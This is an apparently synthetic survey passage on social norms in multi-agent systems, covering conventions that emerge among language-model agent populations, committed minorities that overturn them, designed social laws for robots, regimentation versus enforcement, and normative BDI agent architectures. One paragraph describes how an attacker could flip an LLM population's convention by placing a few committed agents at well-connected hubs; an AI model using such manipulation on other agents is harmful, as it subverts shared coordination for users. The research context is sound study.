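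It is debatable whether such an outcome is still arbitrary. Lewis requires only that agents would keep to the alternative if nearly everyone else did, and in some of these cases they would. Anagnou and Salge, who look for norms in group behaviour, also require that similar populations can end up with different regularities, and large populations of one model do not meet this requirement.

### When agents meet only their neighbours

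In these experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rarely true outside a simulation. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 language-model agents on networks where each could meet only three neighbours. In networks made of tight clusters, pairs ended up choosing the same letter 89% to 94% of the time, but several letters usually remained in use across the network. Agents that linked two clusters matched least often, because their neighbours on either side used different letters.

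Memory had opposite effects in the two kinds of network. In networks without tight clusters, the final rate of matches was 99.6% for agents that remembered two encounters and 85.2% for those that remembered ten, which agrees with Shoham and Tennenholtz's finding that forgetting helps. In clustered networks, agents with the longer memory settled after 190 rounds instead of 926, but on several conventions instead of one.

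The same experiment gives a hint about how these agents choose. With ten letters, copying what others do and repeating what has brought the most reward can lead to different choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' decisions with both strategies and found that a formula based on partners' recent choices fitted better. The agents acted as if they expected their partners to repeat themselves. This is closer to Lewis's account of convention than reward-driven learning is, though a good fit cannot show that a model has expectations.

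The network can also determine which convention wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents using probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded. Agreement took up to twelve times longer in sparse networks, but the same word usually won as when any agent could meet any other. However, GPT-4o populations of 10,000, which always chose "she" over "he" when all agents could meet, chose "he" in 95% of runs when each agent had only four neighbours.

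### How a few agents can overturn a convention

No one gains by abandoning a convention on their own, but a group that refuses to follow it can sometimes get everyone else to switch. Social scientists call people who set out to change a group's norms *norm entrepreneurs*. Simulations usually use a simple version, the *committed minority*, whose members always choose the alternative, whatever happens. They influence others only by causing mismatches, not by arguing or punishing. Because they never switch, each mismatch can sway only the other agent.

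Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in complete agreement on Q or M and added agents committed to the other letter. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that overturned the convention.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Llama 3 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
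| Llama 3.1 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. For comparison, a laboratory experiment with people found that a minority of 25% was needed to overturn a convention, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%. The figures for language models are rough because Flint Ashery and colleagues gave most populations only 30 rounds to change, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory, and each of their tests was run only three times.

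The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on where they are in the network. Passaro and colleagues tested networks of 10,000 agents in which a few hubs had many more connections than the rest. The median share needed was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. In some Llama populations, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the weaker word. An attacker could change a convention by putting a few committed agents in well-connected places, without hacking any existing agent. Reformers could replace a bad convention the same way.

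### Did the models already know the game?

Language models' training data probably includes material about coordination games, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply have reproduced it. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes another match more likely.

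Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that, from each model's perspective, it was playing against one opponent. With a single partner, it makes sense to stick to the first letter that works. In a population, agents that did this rigidly would never agree, because different pairs start with different letters. The narrowing of options is a standard part of the naming game and treats all letters alike, so it cannot explain why agents settle on M rather than Q. Nor would a memorised account of convergence explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention that already works.

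The reply seems convincing about collective bias and tipping points, but less so about models' ability to coordinate. A model may be good at matching its partner because it has read about such games, though the resulting convention would still be real. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people do.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that five models matched in all of their first twenty encounters, always on the first of ten listed names. Each agent could pick that name without learning anything from the others, so this resembles a shared habit more than a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues had ruled out this possibility by shuffling the list for each agent. The newer study also found that six committed agents could overturn a convention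 among 24 within 162 encounters, so at least in that run the agents' choices depended on what others did.

Anagnou and Salge raise a different objection, that the experimenter gives the agents their reason to coordinate. An agent that gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch will probably try to match. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" has no such score, and it is hard to predict which conventions it would help to form. There is some evidence that the reward matters. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents with no incentive to agree still converged on arbitrary choices, but only in groups below a size that depended on the model.

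### What emergence cannot promise

The convention that emerges need not be the best one available. Suppose robots meet in pairs, and each gets 2 if both use widget A, 1 if both use B, and −1 if they differ. If all the robots start with B, every meeting adds 1 to each participant's total for B, while the total for A stays at 0. Under the highest-cumulative-reward rule, no robot will ever try A, although they would all get twice as much if they all used it. Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof does not cover this game, because it assumes that if matching on either action gives a positive reward, matching on the other gives the same reward.

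Conventions can also be unfair. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention places under Mafia control where paying extortion money is the norm. In sharecropping, a less extreme case, a farm labourer and a landowner divide the harvest. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from over 300 Indian villages, where almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and land holdings. How much of the crop a labourer keeps may therefore depend on the village's history as well as the work.

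Finally, agents that readily coordinate may not cooperate when doing so lowers their own reward. Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof shows that agents in the cooperation game who use the highest-cumulative-reward rule will eventually all cooperate, because each mutual defection lowers the total reward for defecting by 2. But in simulations this took so long that the rule was useless for most practical purposes.

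Even then, cooperation lasts only because the agents rely solely on their own records. An agent that has always gained by cooperating keeps doing so, although it would get 3 instead of 1 if it defected. A selfish agent that knew the payoffs would need another reason to cooperate, such as punishment by its peers.

The naming game cannot show whether language models would make such sacrifices, because matching benefits both players. But Flint Ashery and colleagues noticed that their agents often treated the partner as an opponent, and some even accepted a loss to lower the partner's score.

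## How are prescriptive norms designed, and should violation be made impossible?

Agents that learn conventions from experience may take a long time to agree and may settle on a bad one. A designer who knows enough about the system can write the rules before it runs. Shoham and Tennenholtz, in their 1995 work on mobile robots, called such rules *social laws*, which restrict the actions available to agents.

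Their practical case came from Stanford, where researchers planned to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots that members of the department would program individually. No single programmer could anticipate every encounter. The robots could negotiate whenever two of them were about to collide, but with so many robots, they might have to negotiate at every step. If they all kept to the right, they would avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

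### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz modelled the building as an *n* by *n* grid. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell. The robots receive destinations at random times, and the law has to prevent collisions without stopping any robot from reaching its destination.

Their simplest law suits robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot must keep moving along one closed route that winds through the whole grid. On a 4 × 4 grid, the robots pass through the cells in this order and then go from 16 back to 1:

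| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third row** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| **Second row** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| **Bottom row** | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

All the robots advance one cell at the same time, so two robots that start in different cells stay the same distance apart on the route and never collide. The route includes all *n*² cells, so each robot reaches any destination in fewer than *n*² steps.

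However, a robot in cell 2 has to travel 15 steps to reach cell 1, right beside it. On a 100 × 100 grid, a trip to a neighboring cell can take 9,999 steps, although the shortest path between any two cells is at most 198 steps. The law also leaves the robots' programmers nothing to decide.

Robots that can sense others one cell away can follow a better law, which divides the grid into large blocks separated by one-way streets. At a junction, whichever robot arrived first goes first. Inside a block, a fixed pattern of movement keeps the robots in the order in which they entered. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law also prevents all collisions. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n*, so a journey of *n* steps takes about three times as long. The robots spend much of the extra time waiting with their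 engines off, so long journeys use hardly any more energy.

The rules require long waits because restarting after a stop can be slow. If a robot's first move after a stop takes only 1.5 times as long as a normal move, the designer can drop the waiting requirement, and journeys take about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate well might help more than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate.

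### Why useful laws are hard to find

Formally, a social law is a list of actions, each with a condition under which agents may not perform it. For example, a robot may not enter a junction if another robot reached it first. The designer also lists the *focal states*, the situations that agents may need to get to or from. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. Each prohibition makes other agents more predictable but leaves an agent fewer actions to plan with.

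Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can quickly check whether a proposed law is useful, but no known method finds a useful law quickly in every case. The number of possible laws doubles with each prohibition the designer could include, so 40 possible prohibitions allow more than a trillion laws.

A clever method might not need to try every possible law, so the proof that useful laws are hard to find relies on 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-complete. In 3-SAT, each letter in a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z" must be made true or false so that every clause contains something true. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn the list into an agent that has to pass through one state per clause. The agent can use action x to get past a clause only if the clause contains x and the law forbids the action not-x. A law that lets the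 agent reach the end must therefore choose consistently between x and not-x, which solves the logic problem. Any fast method for finding useful laws could then be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

If only a few actions and laws matter in each state, a computer can find a useful law quickly when the number of focal states is fixed, the plans between them are short, and each plan leads through the same states whatever the other agents do. Dropping any of these three requirements makes the problem NP-complete again. The problem is also easy when an agent's state splits into parts that each depend on only a few laws. For instance, a robot's location may depend on the traffic laws but not on a rule about closing windows.

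NP-completeness is also less of an obstacle than it may seem. The designer needs to find the law only once, before the system runs, so a slow calculation may be acceptable. People can also see that keeping to the right is useful without searching through the alternatives.

### Choosing among useful laws

Many different laws may be useful for the same system. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, suggest two criteria for choosing among them. A law is *minimal* if removing one or more of its prohibitions would make it useless. A law is *simpler* than another if it gives agents the same options in situations that the other law treats differently, so agents need to notice less to comply.

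Suppose robots move between stations on a circular track. The law "always move clockwise" prevents collisions and is as simple as possible, since robots need no sensors to follow it. But a robot going to the station just behind it has to travel almost all the way round.

If the robots can see two stations in each direction, a more permissive law is enough. A robot may not stay where it is if another robot is directly behind it, and it may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are both empty. It may always move forwards. The robot behind can safely move forwards because the one in front has to move forwards as well. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that this law is minimal.

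On this track, no law is both minimal and as simple as possible. Designers can simplify any law that distinguishes between situations to "always move clockwise", but they can then relax the simpler law for robots that have room to stop. On a grid, however, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz found a law that meets both criteria.

A minimal law seems better when the agents' goals are likely to change, because it leaves them more options. A simple law is safer when their sensors are unreliable. Most countries let drivers overtake on a two-lane road if nobody is coming the other way, but at night, with poor headlights, it may be better to ban overtaking altogether.

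Designers may also have to consider what people are used to. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2012) argue that a society will accept a law more readily if it changes as little as possible. Counting the moves a law forbids can be a misleading way to measure that change. Suppose an administrator can lend a laptop to any of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. Forbidding the administrator to give it directly to one of them counts as a change, but makes no difference if nobody cares which teacher has it.

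### Which laws would selfish agents keep?

According to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), unconditional obedience has been a basic assumption of research on social laws since Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced it. This assumption is puzzling when a law lowers a self-interested agent's own returns.

One answer is that the agent would be worse off with no law at all. A law is *rational* if it raises each agent's guaranteed payoff, the test Shoham and Tennenholtz applied to the coordination and cooperation games in 1997. But an agent may benefit from a law and still want to break it. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, therefore asks whether a law is *stable*, meaning that no agent can raise its guaranteed payoff by departing from the law while the others obey, and that all the actions the law allows an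 agent guarantee it the same payoff.

The two tests give different results for the games from the first section:

| Law | Guaranteed payoff without the law | Payoff if all obey | Payoff for breaking it alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps right | −1 | 1 | −1 | Rational and stable |
| Everyone cooperates | −2 | 1 | 3 | Rational but not stable |
| Everyone defects | −2 | −2 | −3 | Stable but not rational |

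A rule that everyone keeps right is also a self-sustaining convention, and by choosing the side, the designer only spares drivers a period of collisions. In the cooperation game, no law passes both tests, so a designer who wants selfish agents to cooperate must either change the payoffs or take away the option to defect.

Tennenholtz uses "convention" more broadly than Lewis, for any law that leaves each agent a single action. Other laws leave agents a choice, and sometimes that choice makes the law stable. Suppose two investors each choose from four options, A, B, C and D, and each earns 1 whenever both stick to A and B. The table shows what an investor earns if the other obeys a law against C and D.

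| Investor's choice | Other investor chooses A | Other investor chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **A or B** | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 |
| **D** | 2 | 0 |

The law is stable because it forbids only C and D, leaving the other investor free to choose A or B. If it required the other investor to choose A, this investor could break it and earn 2 from D. If it required the other to choose B, this investor could earn 2 from C. Under the actual law, this investor doesn't know whether the other will choose A or B, so either violation could earn nothing.

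However, this works only if each agent maximises its worst possible payoff, as Tennenholtz assumes. An agent that maximises its average payoff, and thinks the other agent has a 60% chance of choosing A, expects 1.2 from D and would break the law.

Some games have no stable law even for cautious agents. For example, a pursuer wants to take the same road as a fugitive, who wants to take a different one. Whichever roads the law assigns, one of them will want to switch. A law that lets them choose is also unstable if one road guarantees a higher payoff than the other.

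### Should designers make violation impossible?

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's mathematical model, a forbidden action leads to no further state, so an agent cannot perform it, though a real robot could still turn the wrong way. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, discusses how to give a norm practical effect, either by making violations impossible (regimentation) or by responding to them (enforcement).

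Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, compares them using the example of two trains that run in opposite directions and share a narrow tunnel. Neither train may stop in the tunnel, and the eastbound train may enter only when the westbound train is neither inside nor waiting. If both comply, they cannot crash. In a software system, the designer can delete the forbidden moves and use a program called a model checker to verify that no sequence of the remaining moves leads to a crash. A trading site can similarly grey out the options a user isn't allowed to choose.

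Regimentation guarantees compliance, which matters a great deal when a single violation could kill people. It also removes the need for policing. To enforce the tunnel rule with penalties instead, the railway would need someone to detect violations and penalise the drivers, and a penalty would come too late to prevent a crash.

Outside software, though, regimentation can be hard. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) says that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. Bench-Capon recalls an example by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which an army needs two machine gunners to hold their position. It could stop them from deserting by chaining them to their guns, but armies more often punish deserters or try to instil loyalty.

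A more serious problem is that designers cannot foresee every case. If the westbound train breaks down in the tunnel, the eastbound train may have to enter slowly to rescue the passengers, and a regimented system would not allow it. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the similar example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. A designer can add an exception for breakdowns, but only if they think of it. Under enforcement, the driver can break the rule and explain why afterwards.

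However, an agent that is free to make exceptions can make them by mistake. The eastbound driver might wrongly believe that the other train has broken down. One compromise would be to block the train by default but let a dispatcher who can see the whole line release it. This still relies on the dispatcher's judgement, but an impatient driver can no longer cause a crash.

Other critics object to the loss of autonomy. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, complain that most online environments for agents from different owners severely limit the agents' autonomy by constraining their behaviour. For a warehouse robot, the loss seems to matter only when it prevents the robot from doing something useful, such as responding to an emergency. For people, the freedom to choose may also be valuable in itself.

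Bench-Capon also notes an argument that a system without possible violations no longer involves norms. An agent facing a greyed-out button has nothing to decide, so although a norm may have guided the programmer, it does not guide the agent. This is partly a dispute about words, and it does not make regimentation any less effective at preventing crashes. But it matters in practice, because the good record of an agent that has only ever faced barriers is no evidence of how it would behave if a barrier failed or it moved to a system without them.

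Many systems combine the two methods. A station could use ticket barriers, or it could let people board freely and fine those without a ticket. *Governing Governance* describes an enforcement scheme in which a guard removes a passenger who refuses to pay the fine. Even enforcement may therefore need a last step that does not depend on the violator's cooperation.

Regimentation seems best when one violation could be disastrous, a reliable barrier is easy to build, and the designer can foresee nearly all the exceptions. Enforcement is better when violations do limited harm or agents often know things the designer did not.

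### Design or emergence?

*Ali Baba and the Thief, Convention Emergence in Games* (2017) summarises the case for each approach. Agents that work out their own rules may cope better with unexpected events, whereas rules written in advance leave agents fewer decisions to make while the system runs. The table below compares the two in more detail.

| | Design | Emergence |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | The designer must know what agents can do and what they may need to achieve | Each agent may need only its own experience |
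| **Cost** | Finding the law, telling agents about it and, if it is not stable, making them comply | Failed encounters while agents learn |
| **Speed** | Slow to prepare, but can take effect at once | Slower as the population grows, and may never produce agreement |
| **Adaptability** | Poor unless somebody revises the law | Good for new situations, but an established convention can be hard to replace |
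| **Fairness** | The designer can aim for it, but may favour some agents | Depends on history, chance and who meets whom |

*Ali Baba and the Thief* illustrates how unpredictable emergence can be. In each simulation, 100 agents chose between peace and theft. When two peaceful agents met, each kept 1,000. When two thieves met, both ended with nothing. When a thief met a peaceful agent, the thief took part of the peaceful agent's wealth. Half the agents began as thieves. After every round, each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than it had.

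When thieves took 400, peace always spread to everyone if the agents were arranged on a grid or a ring, but only 2% of the time in a small-world network, where short chains of contacts connect most agents, as in many human societies. A designer could forbid theft in any of these networks without waiting for peace to emerge. But the law would not be stable, because a lone thief among peaceful agents would get 1,400 instead of 1,000. The peace that emerged lasted only because the agents copied what succeeded and never worked out that they could gain more by stealing.

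Design does not guarantee fairness either. The tunnel rule always makes the eastbound train wait. Bench-Capon suggests giving the eastbound train priority if the westbound train has a much longer circuit, so that the trains complete more circuits in total. A railway can make that change deliberately, whereas agents with an unfair convention may have nobody who can change it for all of them. But a railway that owned only the westbound train might prefer to keep the rule.

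Designing norms is therefore better when early mistakes would be dangerous, the designer understands the system well, and the agents will comply or somebody can make them. Drivers, for example, should not have to learn by trial and error which side of the road to use. Letting norms emerge is better when mistakes do little harm and the designer cannot know what the agents will need, as with the factory robots whose widgets did not exist when the robots were programmed.

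A system can also start with designed rules and change them as it learns more. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervisor program that monitors the agents, records the circumstances in which they obey or violate each norm, and decides which norms to revise. In a warehouse, the designer could fix the rules against collisions from the start and let the supervisor adjust rules that are less dangerous to break, such as how long a robot may occupy a loading bay.

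## How does a normative agent get from knowing a norm to obeying or violating it?

Enforcement leaves violation possible, so the agent has to decide whether to comply. A *normative agent* represents norms explicitly and takes them into account when it chooses goals, plans or actions. Many such agents extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a general design for programs that choose their own actions.

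### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A BDI agent's *beliefs* are what it takes to be true, and they can be wrong. Its *desires* are outcomes it would like to bring about, though it may not be able to achieve them all. Its *intentions* are the courses of action it has committed to. The programmer supplies a library of plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a list of steps.

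*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues) uses the example of an agent that wants to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, drive if it has a car, use a ride-sharing service or take the train. The train plan has four steps: go to the station, board the train, wait until it arrives and get off.

The agent observes its surroundings, updates its beliefs, works out which desires it can achieve and chooses among them. It then commits to a plan, carries out a step and repeats the cycle. For example, if it learns that its car has broken down, the condition for driving no longer holds and it has to choose another plan.

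Passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine, but the train plan has no step for buying one. The agent would therefore ride without a ticket and not know it had broken a rule. If the programmer added "buy a ticket" as a fifth step, the agent would comply on every journey, but it still would not know the rule and could not decide to break it.

### Keeping norms separate from goals

To decide whether to obey a norm, an agent needs to store it as a norm. *Deliberate Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) proposed a design for agents that do this. According to Criado Pacheco's *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, these agents represent norms explicitly and can deliberately follow or violate them.

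If the ticket norm were turned into an ordinary desire to have a ticket, an agent that gave up the ticket to buy lunch would only have preferred one desire to another. It would have no record of having broken a rule and no standard for judging other passengers. Criado Pacheco makes this point about a design by Gaertner that translates norms directly into intentions.

Some agents have explicit norms but no choice about whether to try to obey them. In Kollingbaum's NoA design, agents have no goals except their obligations, so they always try to comply and violate a norm mainly when it conflicts with another one. Like regimentation, this design may cause problems in situations that nobody foresaw. López y López (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, imagines a robot lawnmower that must keep away from lakes but can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards a lake.

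Castelfranchi and colleagues described which decisions a normative agent has to make but, according to Criado Pacheco, did not specify how it should make them. Later designs had to supply the procedure.

### From hearing of a norm to acting on it

An agent first has to recognise that a norm exists. In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, Criado, Argente and colleagues distinguish between being told about a norm, for example by a leader, and inferring it from what most agents do or from which actions are punished or rewarded. Either kind of evidence can be misleading, so their agent assigns each norm a number between 0 and 1. This number might represent the reputation of whoever announced the norm, or how widely other agents seem to accept it.

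The agent then has to judge whether the norm applies to it. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, uses one format for every norm, with fields for its addressees, the context in which it holds and any exceptions. The format also includes what the norm requires, who benefits, and any rewards and punishments. The ticket norm addresses passengers, holds on trains and might make an exception for children under five.

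An agent can adopt a norm that is addressed to it, which means accepting the norm as a responsibility. López y López and colleagues add three conditions. The agent must not have adopted the norm already, it must recognise the authority that issued it, and it must have a reason to stay in the society that the norm governs. It has a reason to stay if it can still achieve its important goals there, even at the expense of others. For example, a commuter could accept the railway's ticket rules but ignore a stranger on the platform who demands a fee.

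López y López's thesis lists more specific reasons why an agent might adopt another agent's goal. The other agent may be able to threaten it or offer it something in exchange. It may also owe the other agent a favour, or both may belong to a group whose members help one another.

An agent that has adopted a norm must still decide whether to obey it on a given occasion. The norm becomes *active* when its context holds and no exception applies. The agent then checks whether complying would interfere with any of its current goals before deciding.

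Finally, the decision has to change what the agent pursues. Conte and colleagues argued that a norm can influence an agent's behaviour only by becoming one of its goals. In the model by López y López and colleagues, an agent that obeys a norm adds the norm's requirements to its goals. It removes the goals that complying makes impossible and those that the reward will achieve without further effort. An agent that violates the norm removes the goals that the punishment will make impossible.

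Suppose a commuter has $5, enough for a ticket or lunch but not both, and a fine would use up its holiday savings. If it obeys the norm, it adds the ticket to its goals and drops lunch. If it violates the norm, it keeps lunch but drops the holiday. It drops the holiday before being caught because López y López and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that punishment always follows a violation.

### Settling conflicts by rank

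The commuter still needs a way to choose between the ticket and lunch. In 2001, Broersen and colleagues proposed BOID, a design named after its components, which are beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The programmer ranks the components, and when they conflict, the agent follows the higher-ranked one.

In effect, the agent goes through the components in order and accepts whatever is compatible with what it has already accepted. Beliefs usually come first, because an agent that ranks desires above beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. The table shows the same commuter under two rankings. In both cases, the commuter believes it can afford only one purchase, is obliged to buy a ticket, intends to take the train and wants lunch.

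| Step | Beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires | Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Accepts that $5 buys a ticket or lunch, not both | Accepts that $5 buys a ticket or lunch, not both |
| **2** | Accepts the obligation to buy a ticket | Keeps the intention to take the train |
| **3** | Keeps the intention to take the train | Accepts the desire for lunch |
| **4** | Rejects the desire for lunch | Rejects the obligation to buy a ticket |
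| **Result** | Buys a ticket and obeys | Buys lunch, rides without a ticket and violates |

An agent with the first ranking is called social, and one with the second is called selfish. Criado Pacheco notes that BOID agents violate norms only when there is a conflict. If the selfish agent had $10, its desire for lunch would no longer conflict with its obligation, so it would buy both.

However, the ranking does not depend on how much is at stake. The selfish commuter would choose lunch over a ticket whether the fine was $10 or $1,000, unless the programmer gave it a separate desire to avoid the fine. The social commuter would buy a ticket even if going without lunch would make it ill. Criado Pacheco considers a fixed ranking suitable only for controlled environments, and quotes a warning by Castelfranchi and colleagues that agents with fixed protocols "have no ways to respond to unpredictable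 changes".

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, go further and say that social BOID agents regiment norms, since they always choose to fulfil their obligations. This is partly right, although the agent's own ranking, rather than a barrier in the station, prevents violation. But the agent still represents the obligation, and a programmer can make it capable of violation just by changing the ranking.

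### What each strategy checks

López y López replaces the single ranking with a set of strategies that differ in what the agent considers before it decides. The last column of the table applies them to the commuter with $5, who faces a fine for violating the ticket norm but gets no reward for obeying it.

| Strategy | The agent obeys an active norm if | The commuter |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | Always | Buys a ticket |
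| **Rebellious** | Never | Does not buy one |
| **Fearful** | The norm carries any punishment | Buys a ticket |
| **Greedy** | The norm carries any reward | Does not buy one |
| **Pressured** | The punishment would thwart goals that matter more than those it would lose by obeying | Buys a ticket if the holiday matters more than lunch |
| **Opportunistic** | The reward would advance goals that matter more than those it would lose by obeying | Does not buy one |
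| **Simple imitation** | Another addressee has obeyed the norm | Does what it has seen another passenger do |
| **Reasoned imitation** | It has seen others rewarded for obeying and punished for violating | Cannot use this strategy, as there is no reward |
| **Reciprocation** | Obeying would benefit someone who has helped it before | Buys a ticket if it owes the railway a favour |

The fearful and pressured strategies both respond to punishment but can lead to different decisions. A fearful agent only checks whether the norm carries a punishment. It would buy a ticket to avoid a one-cent fine, or to avoid losing a privilege it never uses. A pressured agent works out which of its own goals the punishment would affect. In an example from López y López, the punishment for violating a norm to wear fashionable clothes is social rejection, which has no effect on somebody who does not care about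 being accepted.

Greedy and opportunistic agents differ in the same way. If a mother promises her child a spinach pie for cleaning his room and the child dislikes spinach, a greedy child would still clean the room because there is a reward, but an opportunistic one would not.

Under the pressured strategy, an agent violates a norm that conflicts with none of its goals if the punishment wouldn't affect them either. López y López's reason is that complying would make no sense. This is odd, because violating the norm would do the agent no good either, and many people would follow a harmless rule just because it is the rule. A pressured agent also violates a norm when the goals that punishment would hinder are equal in importance to those that obeying would hinder. It obeys only when the goals threatened by punishment are more important.

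Imitation can give contradictory answers. Under the simple version, an agent can take any other passenger's behaviour as a reason to pay or not to pay, so the rule does not settle what to do when some passengers have paid and others have not. López y López suggests that agents could follow the majority instead. Reasoned imitation also leaves a case unsettled. It covers situations where compliance is rewarded and violation is punished, and situations where neither happens, but not those where the authorities reliably punish violation and fail to reward compliance.

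Agents can also combine strategies. López y López calls an agent selfish if it is both pressured and opportunistic, so it obeys when either a threat or a reward gives it enough reason.

Simulations compared societies whose agents all used the same strategy with societies that mixed strategies. Criado Pacheco reports that social strategies made societies more stable, because agents nearly always achieved the goals that the norms set. Agents who put their own goals first did not reliably achieve more of them, because their goals conflicted and punishments interfered. The simulations had a working system of punishments, so putting their own goals first might help agents more where enforcement is weak.

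Criado Pacheco objects that López y López's agents have no motivation to comply if they know of no punishments or rewards. This is true of the fearful, greedy, pressured and opportunistic strategies but not of the social strategy, though a social agent complies without weighing anything. Reciprocation seems to be the best counterexample, because the agent considers whom the norm benefits and may obey even if nobody would punish it.

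### Norms as one influence among several

Later designs let a norm make an option more or less attractive. *NBDI* (Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, 2011) describes agents that score each norm by how much obeying or violating it would help them achieve their desires. Its example is a rescue agent that wants to evacuate aid workers from a dangerous place in bad weather. A commander has issued three norms, and each desire, reward or punishment counts for one point.

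| Norm | Score for obeying | Score for violating |
|---|---|---|
| **Evacuate the workers** | +3 | −1 |
| **Do not evacuate anyone in bad weather** | −1 | −2 |
| **Do not use helicopters in bad weather** | +1 | −1 |

Obeying the first norm scores +3 because the agent already wants to evacuate the workers and would receive two rewards. Each norm is worth obeying on its own, but the agent cannot obey both of the first two. If it evacuates the workers, it gets 3 for obeying the first norm and −2 for violating the second, a total of 1. If it stays, it gets −1 for obeying the second and −1 for violating the first, a total of −2. It therefore evacuates the workers and knowingly violates the second norm.

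The scores do not quite follow from the published procedure, which counts a punishment as negative only if it forbids something the agent wants. The punishments here oblige the agent to hand back troops or helicopters, so violating any of the norms should score 0. The agent would still evacuate the workers, but it would reject the second norm before any conflict arose, because complying with it would score −1 and violating it would score 0.

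Each obligation that the agent decides to obey then raises the priority of a desire or plan by one point, and each prohibition lowers it by one. The third norm therefore counts against flying, but the agent would still choose a helicopter plan that started two points ahead of the others. This procedure is less strict than the description by Yan and colleagues, who say that NBDI agents select only desires that comply with their norms. Neto and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on this one scenario and had not yet compared it with other designs.

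In Criado and colleagues' model, norms also influence the agent by degrees. The agent looks for the set of beliefs, desires and norms that fit together best, and obeys the norms in that set by turning them into positive or negative desires with strengths between 0 and 1. The strengths of the positive and negative desires for the same outcome cannot add up to more than 1. If a prohibition gives the agent an aversion of 0.7 to riding without a ticket, its desire to do so can be no stronger than 0.3. An even stronger desire for something else could still lead it to choose a plan that breaks the rule.

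### Changing the plan instead of dropping it

Some earlier designs dealt with a prohibition by removing every plan that contained the forbidden action. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues argue that this limits the agent more than the norm requires. Their 2015 design, ν-BDI, rules out only some ways of carrying out a plan.

In their example, the plan for a flood is to close off the flooded area, evacuate the people to a second area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from one of the next three areas in numerical order.

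Suppose area 1 is flooded, areas 2 to 5 are not at high risk, and closing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. The plan also requires the emergency services to come from a higher-numbered area than the one that receives the evacuees. This leaves six possible combinations. Only evacuating people to area 3 and sending help from area 4 complies with both norms. A design that removed the whole plan would also remove this compliant option.

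If area 3 were also at high risk, no plan would comply with both norms. The agent could evacuate people to unsafe area 2 and send help from area 4, or evacuate them to area 4 and send help from area 5, which is too far away. ν-BDI lets agents violate norms selectively when they could not otherwise achieve a goal, and choose between plans by their utility. Meneguzzi and colleagues also evaluated their algorithms in a running system. However, the design assumes that actions always succeed, so the agent does not consider that a failed evacuation could make it violate a norm it meant to obey.

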